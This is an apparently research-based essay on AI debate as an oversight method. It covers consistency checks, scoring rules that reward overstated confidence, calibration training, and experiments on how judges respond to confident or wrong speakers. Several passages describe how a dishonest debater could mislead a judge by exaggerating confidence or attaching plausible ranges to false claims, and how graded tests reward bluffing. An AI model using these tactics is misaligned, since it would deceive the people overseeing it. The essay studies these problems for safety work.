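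Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, first tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. They rotated or reflected the board in 200,000 positions without pawns, which doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Leela had no intent to deceive, so contradictions like these are evidence of error rather than lying.

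Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced contradictions by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but did not eliminate them. A second program that deliberately looked for positions that would cause contradictions found up to nine times more of the larger ones than random sampling did. An examiner in a debate also looks for questions that will produce contradictions, so failure rates on ordinary questions probably understate how often an honest debater would be caught contradicting itself.

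Fluri and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. On the negation check, a violation is strong if the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite add up to more than 120% or less than 80%.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
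| Rewording the question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simpler checks, but it still failed most of the time on Bayes' rule, which concerns how the probability of one event depends on another. Conditioning in debate relies on the same skill. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times in identical wording, they found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. Copies that can state probabilities may therefore agree quite well on a question in fixed wording, but contradict one another when the examiner rephrases it or approaches it from another direction.

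These models are old, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested reliably handled simple structures, such as mutually exclusive events. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which tested forecasts about stock prices, found more incoherence where the forecasts had richer logical relationships, even in models that were more coherent on simpler tasks. The two results are compatible if models have learned the easy rules but still struggle with many connected claims, such as those in a long debate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes incoherence as the norm when a model forecasts each event separately, because nothing makes it reconcile the answers. The same is true of saved copies that answer separately.

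More coherent models tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared the size of models' violations with their Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better). On questions from forecasting websites, violations of one rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. The negation check was much less dependable, with a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* also found that more coherent models were generally more accurate.

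This is weaker support for consistency checks in debate than it first appears, because the correlations compare different models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* acknowledges that stronger models may be better at both tasks. In debate, the two debaters are usually copies of the same model, one honest and the other not. A judge needs to know whether the more coherent copy is more likely to be right, and comparing strong models with weak ones does not settle that. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but their experiments did not compare honest models with lying ones.

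A bad forecaster can also pass consistency checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* points out that answering 50% to everything satisfies several of them, including negation and rewording. A forecaster that imagines one complete future, and gives 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else, satisfies all ten checks because its answers describe a world that could exist. If the real future is different, those answers can be as wrong as possible. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post made a similar point about human worldviews, in which one wrong belief often explains away the contradictions that another would cause.

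But inventing a whole consistent world is much harder than memorising one answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* predicts that a forecaster will struggle to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world. A judge therefore has a reason to prefer questions that connect many claims over repeated questions about one claim. Repetition catches an honest debater whose copies answer at random but misses a liar who has memorised an answer. Connected questions are harder for the liar, but they are also where honest models have contradicted themselves most.

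The effect of a consistency check also depends on how it measures inconsistency. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* scores a pair of forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. A forecaster that gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation scores about 0.010. One that gives 99% and 11% scores about 0.057 by the same formula, although both pairs add up to 110%. A debate rule using this measure would be more lenient towards small inconsistencies in uncertain claims than in confident ones, whereas a judge who only asks whether two answers differ would treat both the same.

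Making a forecaster more coherent does not reliably make it more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the forecasts to make them consistent with each other. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks they were adjusted to pass, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues also saw gains on one check but not another when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

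Rewarding accuracy seems to work better. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts, and the model became less incoherent even though they had not trained it for coherence. This method requires known outcomes, which a debate judge usually doesn't have.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* explains why mechanically forcing two conflicting forecasts to agree can fail. At least one is wrong, but the numbers alone do not show which, so the change may move the better forecast towards the worse one. The paper proposes examining the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast instead. In a debate, the judge would similarly ask what each copy knew and assumed when it answered, before treating the difference between their answers as a sign of lying.

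## Why does a win-or-lose verdict reward overstated confidence?

An honest debater can lose for expressing uncertainty even if it never contradicts itself. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, two debaters each state the probability that a claim is true. The honest debater correctly says 98%, and its dishonest opponent says 99.99%. The judge finds out whether the claim is true and picks the debater whose figure was closer. The dishonest debater's figure is closer whenever the claim is true, so it wins 98% of these debates.

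The judge is acting rationally, since it correctly picks the closer figure every time and isn't swayed by a confident tone. But a win-or-lose verdict counts each result as a single win, whatever the size of the errors. When the claim is true, the opponent is closer by only about two percentage points. When the claim is false, both debaters are badly wrong, but the opponent is much further off. The opponent put the chance of the claim being false at 1 in 10,000, while the honest debater put it at 1 in 50.

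The honest debater could win by raising its figure to 99.999%, and its opponent could then go higher, until both claimed to be certain. But exaggerating only helps a debater if it favours the more likely answer. If the correct figure is 30%, a debater that says 100% loses 70% of the time to one that says 30%, so it would do better to say 0%. Debaters therefore still have a reason to work out which answer is more likely, but no reason to tell the judge whether they are 60% or 98% sure.

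### Scoring the probabilities

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to score debaters with a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule awards points based on the probability a debater stated and what turned out to be true. It is proper if a debater can expect the most points by stating the probability it believes.

One such rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. A debater that was certain of the actual outcome scores zero, and any other debater scores less. The scores in the example are as follows.

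| | Claim is true (98% of the time) | Claim is false (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater, says 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Opponent, says 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |
| Honest debater's lead | −0.020 | 5.298 | 0.086 |

The opponent still comes out ahead in the 98% of debates where the claim is true, but by only 0.02 nats each time. In the 2% where the claim is false, it falls behind by 5.3 nats. The honest debater gave that outcome a 2% chance and the opponent gave it 0.01%, which is 200 times less, and the natural logarithm of 200 is 5.3. On average, the honest debater leads by about 0.086 nats. Barnes and Christiano informally describe this kind of score as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other.

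The same reasoning works for any belief. A debater that believes a claim with probability p and states q expects a score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. The debater therefore maximises its expected score by stating p.

The Brier score, which uses squared error, is also proper. The next table compares both scores with a win-or-lose verdict when an honest debater faces an opponent that always says 99.99%.

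| Honest debater's figure | Debates the opponent wins under a win-or-lose verdict | Honest debater's average lead, logarithmic score | Honest debater's average lead, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 3.01 | 0.160 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.34 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.010 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.086 | 0.0004 |

Both scores strongly discourage a debater from inflating 60% confidence to near certainty, but they do little to discourage inflating 98%, and the Brier score does less than the other.

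Small average leads are also hard to learn from, because they depend on rare events. At 98%, the honest debater outscores the opponent only when the claim is false. In 34 such debates, there is about an even chance that no claim is false and the opponent comes out ahead every time. After 100 debates, the opponent has the better total 13% of the time under the logarithmic score and 40% of the time under the Brier score. A learning algorithm that sees thousands of similar debates will average out this noise. But teaching a debater to say 99.9% instead of 99.99% takes far more data, because claims that deserve 99.9% are false only once in 1,000 cases.

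### Forecasting contests

A proper scoring rule loses its effect if the scores are used only to decide who wins. In the 98% example, the opponent has the higher score in 98% of debates, so awarding it those wins would bring back the original problem. Barnes and Christiano therefore train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

The game can still be zero-sum if each debater receives its own score minus its opponent's. The subtraction does not affect what a debater should say, because its own figure does not affect its opponent's score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) credits a version of this device for any number of forecasters to Kilgour and Gerchak.

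When forecasters compete for a prize instead, they can gain by overstating their confidence. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which quadruples her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

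Witkowski and colleagues also describe a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler, in which two forecasters care partly about their scores and partly about beating each other. The more they care about beating each other, the less a proper score encourages honest reports, and they typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Something similar happens in real contests. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the website Kaggle to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament, told the site that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

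Witkowski and colleagues prove that if forecasts and results alone determine who wins a contest, honesty cannot be strictly the best policy for every forecaster. The contest has a limited number of possible winners, but a forecaster can state any of infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast don't affect who wins.

Choosing the winner partly by chance removes the reward for overstated confidence. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize. The organisers then add half the difference between their scores to the higher scorer's chance and subtract it from the other's. The scores must lie between 0 and 1, so the organisers can use 1 minus the squared error. In the debate example, this lottery gives the honest debater a 49.98% chance of winning if the claim is true and a 51.97% chance if it is false, or 50.02% on average. Honesty now gives a debater the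 best chance of winning, but the lottery picks the honest debater barely more often than a coin toss would.

Witkowski and colleagues show that this lottery can be improved little when there are two forecasters and a single event. Under mild technical conditions, a contest that makes honesty strictly the best strategy cannot favour the better forecaster more strongly than the lottery does without sometimes favouring the worse one. No such contest can reliably favour the forecaster who is better by the logarithmic score, because that score has no lower limit. With many independent events, the organisers can run a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

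People training debaters do not need a lottery, because they can use the score itself as the reward. But they would again reward overstated confidence if they trained several debaters on the score and then kept the one that won the most debates.

Exaggerated forecasts can sometimes help the people who use them. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, under one set of assumptions about what forecasters know, simple averages are more accurate when the forecasts are strategic than when they are honest. Each honest forecaster is too cautious because she has only part of the evidence, and exaggeration corrects for this. This is a weak defence of exaggeration in debate because the two debaters are often copies of one model with much the same knowledge. Witkowski and colleagues add that better methods of combining forecasts can use honest reports and consistently outperform simple averages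 in practice.

### Right-or-wrong grading

A similar incentive may help explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests of these models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under such grading, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores.

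Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a graded rubric, but it might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case against accuracy-based tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

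This kind of grading encourages bluffing even more than a win-or-lose debate does, because a model taking a test gains by guessing even if it is probably wrong. In the debate example, a debater gains by overstating its confidence only if the claim is more likely true than false. Otherwise, an opponent who gives a more modest figure would usually be closer to the truth.

Guessing can also make a model inconsistent. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Cross-examination would expose a debater that did this, while answering "I don't know" each time would have been honest and consistent. But if training punished contradictions without rewarding "I don't know", the debater could learn to give the same wrong date every time.

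Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should say "I don't know". One that is 95% sure would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. The grader learns only whether the model's confidence is above the threshold, which is less than a proper scoring rule would reveal, but the model does not have to state a number.

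### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested whether a proper scoring rule works as a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. For a third of the questions they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

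One version of the model received one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Another was scored the same way, but also stated its confidence and lost the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if not). Damani and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. An error of 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points on average.

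| Training reward | Correct answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with the Brier score and 0.26 without it, and accuracy was almost the same. Changing the reward helped much more than changing the instructions. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

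The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions. On familiar ones, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The model never had to state its confidence during training, so it had no direct incentive to exaggerate. A debater that must state probabilities and receives only a win or a loss would have that incentive, so the experiment may understate the effect in debate.

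Damani and colleagues chose the Brier score because the logarithmic score can reward deliberate mistakes. A calibrated model whose answer has probability p of being right gets an average of p points for correctness. The Brier score subtracts an average of p(1 − p), leaving p², so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher average score. Under the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right averages 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores exactly zero. If the two parts of the reward have equal weight, this is true whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

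This trick would be harder to use if both debaters had to give a probability for the same claim, because neither could switch to an easier one. Where debaters choose their own claims, the scoring rule would need a limit, such as treating every figure above 99% as 99%. But that limit would also cut the honest debater's average lead in the 98% example from 0.086 nats to about 0.004.

Rewarding calibration also reduced contradictions, although Damani and colleagues did not penalise them. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The model trained with the Brier score had totals close to 100% on the kind of question used in training. On other questions its totals were too high, but much closer to 100% than those of the model trained without it. A model might still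 give high confidence to contradictory answers after this training.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives a model one point for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. After training with this reward, the model Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, because it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

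A reward for saying "I don't know" would, on its own, favour a model that never answered anything. Irving and colleagues similarly feared that a debater could win by always pleading ignorance. The experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that the size of the reward matters, and that moderate rewards cut wrong answers without greatly reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

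### When the judge does not know the answer

All these training methods need known answers. Without them, a debater's score has to depend on what the judge comes to believe. The disagreement also shrinks as a debate narrows to one small claim. A dishonest debater can attack a sound 30-step argument by giving each step a 96% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, that implies only a 29% chance that the whole argument is sound, although the debater has barely disputed any one step.

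Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each map already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. The largest disagreement on any single claim was between about 100% and 96%. They estimated that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, and thought this was probably unreasonable.

The logarithmic score shows why the judge has to be so sure. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9%, its opponent says 96%, and the rules use the judge's probability that the claim is true to calculate each debater's expected score. The honest debater scores higher only if the judge's probability is above about 98.9%. A sensible judge who says 97%, because laypeople are sometimes wrong about physics, would give the dishonest debater the better score and so penalise the honest debater for confidence that is fully justified.

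In effect, the rule rewards debaters for predicting the judge. A debater does best by stating the average probability it expects the judge to settle on, and that figure will be affected if the judge favours confident speakers. The figure may be close to the debater's own belief if the judge is well informed and unbiased, but a debate judge usually knows much less than the debaters.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model that explicitly scores debaters against the judge's belief. In this "feature debate", the world is a list of facts that both debaters know, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1. Each debater states an answer, and they take turns revealing facts. The judge then forms a belief, and each debater's reward is the distance between its opponent's answer and that belief, minus the distance between its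 own answer and that belief.

This is not a proper scoring rule for probabilities. If the debaters were unsure and the judge later learned the truth, the debater that said 99.99% would gain 0.0199 in 98% of debates and lose 0.0199 in the rest, for an average gain of about 0.019. Witkowski and colleagues note that scoring by plain distance encourages forecasters to report the median. For a claim 98% likely to be true, the median outcome is that it is true, so the best report is 100%. Kovařík and Carey suggest trying other payments, such as dividing the reward in inverse proportion to each debater's distance. If the judge learned the truth, the debater that said 99.99% would then take about 98.5% of the reward on average, so this rule would encourage exaggeration about as much as a win-or-lose verdict.

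The debaters in the basic model know every fact, so they have no uncertainty to exaggerate, but they can still do best by misreporting what they know. For example, suppose three coins are all heads up, and a judge who cannot see them must say whether the number of heads is odd. Each debater can reveal two coins or waste its turns on irrelevant facts. If one debater truthfully says the probability is 100% and reveals two coins, the judge still thinks the third is equally likely to be heads or tails. If its opponent says 50% and reveals nothing useful, the judge ends at 50% and the opponent wins. Both debaters therefore do best by saying 50%, even though they know the number is odd.

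## Do human judges punish hedging and changes of mind?

People tend to mark down speakers who say they are unsure, but they often accept a probability or a range. They also lose faith in a confident speaker when they find out the speaker was wrong. Most of this evidence comes from experiments with advisers and witnesses, so its relevance to debate depends on whether an opponent can show the judge that a confident claim is false. These experiments provide much less evidence about how people react when a speaker changes their mind.

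### Why people prefer confident advisers

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who each stated how likely several stocks were to rise in value. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

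In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct judgments the students thought the adviser had made. This is a mistake if the advisers lean the same way. An adviser who gives a stock a 90% chance of rising and one who gives it 60% have both predicted a rise, so they are either both right or both wrong.

Barnes and Christiano give an example in which even a rational judge rewards exaggeration. A human judge who also likes large numbers would give debaters a stronger incentive to exaggerate.

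### How a speaker hedges

People can prefer confident advisers without disliking uncertain advice. In 11 studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, gave 4,806 participants advice about an uncertain event and asked them to rate the advice or choose between two advisers. Participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who were "not sure". But they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When participants had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

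Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that participants disliked it when a seemingly confident adviser added "probably". A debater who thinks a program is 80% likely to be safe might therefore do better to say "I put it at 80%" than "probably" or "I'm not sure". Wording can matter for claims of certainty too, according to the title of *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024).

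These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, but the comparisons were different. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and the students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with flat predictions about events that nobody could be sure of. People who know that an event is uncertain can see that a flat prediction is overconfident, but they may not be able to tell that an adviser who said 90% should have said 70%. If so, a dishonest debater would do better to claim 95% confidence than complete certainty.

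A second set of studies, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), tested whether people act on uncertain advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made their own predictions, mostly about sport, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only the guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose to submit either their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned more money if the one they chose was accurate.

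Adding the interval made participants about three percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The effect was in this direction in nine of the ten sports studies and statistically significant in five. The effect is small but hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally punish stated uncertainty.

The interval's effect did not depend on the quality of the advice. One study worsened good forecasts of the number of hits in baseball games by randomly adding or subtracting between five and eight hits. If this holds in debate, a dishonest debater could make a false claim more persuasive by attaching a plausible range to it. Human judges might then reward debaters for sounding calibrated, whether or not they are.

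A debate judge may also expect more certainty than a sports fan does. Rude (2023) suggested in a talk that the conflicting findings on confidence might depend on the kind of uncertainty people think they face. Nobody expects an adviser to know next week's football score, but a judge may expect a competent programmer to know whether a program can crash, and treat "70%" as an admission of incompetence. In one of their 2023 studies, Gaertig and Simmons did ask about something already settled, which was how many of 100 people in an earlier survey had said they preferred politics to sport. Giving an interval did not make the advice less persuasive there either, but participants would hardly have expected the adviser to know the exact number.

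Judges also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the context suggested that certainty was reasonable.

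Choosing thoughtful judges might therefore help an honest debater that hedges, but this may depend on the kind of thoughtfulness. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people with a greater need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking) seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly. Reflective judges might also favour confidence if a dishonest debater convinced them that the question has an obvious answer, because the exception that Palmeira and Heath found would then apply.

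### When people learn that a confident speaker was wrong

Confidence makes a speaker less credible once people see the speaker make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this in two experiments with college students, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. Tenney and colleagues conclude that listeners care whether a speaker's confidence matches how much the speaker knows.

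The mistake affected how much participants trusted the rest of the testimony, even though it was not about the accident itself. An honest debater that hedges would therefore have some protection, unlike one that states everything flatly, if one of its minor claims proved false.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, which is closer to the format of a debate. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. When they had evidence of how well a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, they relied on that. Without such evidence, MacCoun and colleagues argue, people assume that confidence is a sign of being right.

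Correcting for poor calibration may take more skill than relying on the confidence heuristic. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that five- and six-year-olds, like adults, used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only the adults marked speakers down for poor calibration.

People also consider whether a speaker had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe two confident witnesses. One mistakenly identifies the right person's identical twin. The other identifies the right person, but security footage shows that the witness never saw the person's face. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who was wrong, while weak evidence damaged trust in one who was right.

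An honest debater that withdraws a confident claim might therefore keep the judge's trust by explaining why the claim had been reasonable. But this would work only if the judge could recognise a good reason. Anyone can understand a mistake about identical twins, but a judge who cannot read code may not be able to tell whether a programmer's mistake was reasonable.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much an adviser's credibility depends on whether people find out about the adviser's errors. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then suggested a ten-pound range, and participants could revise their estimates. Confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. In the main part of the task, accurate advisers were right about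 all five photographs and inaccurate ones were wrong about all five. The researchers varied confidence and accuracy separately, so confidence did not predict accuracy.

The second of the two studies had 377 participants, most of them students. Only some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right. Participants rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

| What participants learned | Credibility of a confident adviser | Credibility of an unconfident adviser |
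|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| The adviser was right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |

Confidence raised an adviser's credibility when participants could not check the advice, and lowered it when they saw that the advice was wrong. On these figures, an adviser who is always wrong gains 0.34 points by sounding confident if nobody finds out, and loses 0.59 if people do. Sounding confident would therefore raise the adviser's credibility on average unless people found out more than about 37% of the time. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that liars could gain credibility by sounding confident even if people sometimes catch them.

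The results for influence were less reassuring. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far participants moved their estimates towards the adviser's suggestion. Participants who learned nothing about the adviser's accuracy moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's suggestion and 60% of the way towards an unconfident adviser's. When participants learned whether the adviser was right, confidence made no significant difference to influence. It stopped being an advantage but did not become a disadvantage, even though people rated confident, inaccurate advisers as the least credible. Influence may be a better guide than credibility to how judges would decide debates, because a verdict depends on what the judge ends up believing.

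The participants also had unusually clear evidence of overconfidence. If an adviser really were right 95% of the time, the chance of five independent errors in a row would be about 1 in 3.2 million. A debate judge may see only one error, which is much weaker evidence.

Confidence can also discourage people from checking whether a speaker is right. In a third group, participants could exchange one of the lottery tickets they were trying to win for feedback. Among those with an unconfident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confident advisers in this group moved participants 77% of the way towards their suggestions, compared with 54% for unconfident ones. Errors are therefore more damaging to a confident speaker if people discover them, but people are less likely to check for them.

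### Whether an opponent can expose the error

In these experiments, the researchers told participants that a speaker had made a mistake, whereas a debate judge hears about mistakes from an opponent who wants to win and may be lying. If the opponent merely asserts that a confident claim is false, the judge is left with two confident speakers who contradict each other.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued over questions about science fiction stories that they had read and the judge had not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Both could prove some of their claims by showing the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. If one debater misdescribed a scene, the other could quote the relevant passage instead of asking the judge to take their word for it.

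The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge spoke to a single expert who defended the correct answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Dishonest experts fooled the judges in 40% of their consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they failed to get a dishonest expert to reveal key evidence, which an opponent in a debate can supply without being asked.

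But opponents did not always do so. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer failed to present important evidence, and in 21% the debaters did not respond properly to each other. These percentages are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts.

Some judges also ended the debate too soon. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one round, before either side had much chance to reply. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching to the other answer.

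An overconfident judge is tempted to stop early. Judges scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, and lost 0.05 points each time they asked for another round. A judge who is 99% sure expects to lose only about 0.08 points by stopping, so another round seems barely worth the 0.05-point penalty. But if that judge is right only 88% of the time, stopping loses about 0.81 points on average, so the judge would be underestimating the possible benefit of further debate by a factor of ten.

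The 88% in this example is the accuracy that Michael and colleagues found among debate judges who were at least 95% confident. The judges' final probabilities had a calibration error of 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Debate judges tended to be too cautious when they were less than 90% confident, but they were overconfident between 90% and 100%.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the questions, because the debaters sometimes thought the official answer was arguable or wrong. The researchers used the debaters' ratings to estimate that even an ideal judge would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time. This probably does not explain all of the overconfidence, since a good judge should have been less confident on arguable questions.

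The judges also had advantages that people supervising AI systems may lack. They learned the correct answer after every debate, so they could see which kinds of argument had misled them. Most had experience of competitive debating, and they took turns as debaters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports a much worse result from 2026, in which the most confident human judges were right less than half the time.

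Judges may miss errors even when they have time to investigate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. The freelancers could check the answers online, and half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

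No opponent challenged those answers, so the result does not show that debate would fail. In an earlier experiment, however, Recchia and colleagues gave some participants a written argument for each of two possible answers and let them question GPT-3.5. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who could only question the model and 75% for the model alone. Neither written argument was a reply to the other, so the pair did not include the corrections that debaters might make to each other's mistakes.

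### Contradictions and changes of mind

Being wrong is different from being inconsistent. The advisers in the experiments by Sah and colleagues and in the 2023 studies by Gaertig and Simmons never revised their advice. A judge who accepts "70%" may not accept a move from 70% to 30%.

Palmeira and Heath found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied more, sometimes even when their average confidence was lower. This should help an honest debater that is 95% sure of one claim and 60% sure of another. But while a speaker whose confidence varies between claims seems to be judging each one on its merits, a speaker who revises their confidence in a single claim may seem to have been careless the first time.

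People may also be poor at judging consistency separately from other qualities. In the first study by Sah and colleagues, 184 participants rated how consistent, competent and reliable their adviser was, and how much they liked and trusted the adviser. A single factor explained about 74% of the variation in these ratings, which means people who thought well of an adviser tended to call the adviser consistent too. If debate judges do the same, their view of which debater was more consistent may mostly reflect which one they already preferred.

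A change of confidence can still be a valuable warning. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an investigator might tell a hesitant witness that they had picked the right suspect. The witness would then express more confidence when next asked, and the jury would see an honest, confident witness who was wrong. A record of the original hesitation would have helped the jury. In debate, cross-examination can provide a similar record.

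In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. The judges were told only to work out which answer was correct, without the heavy penalties for exposed lies that Irving and colleagues originally proposed.

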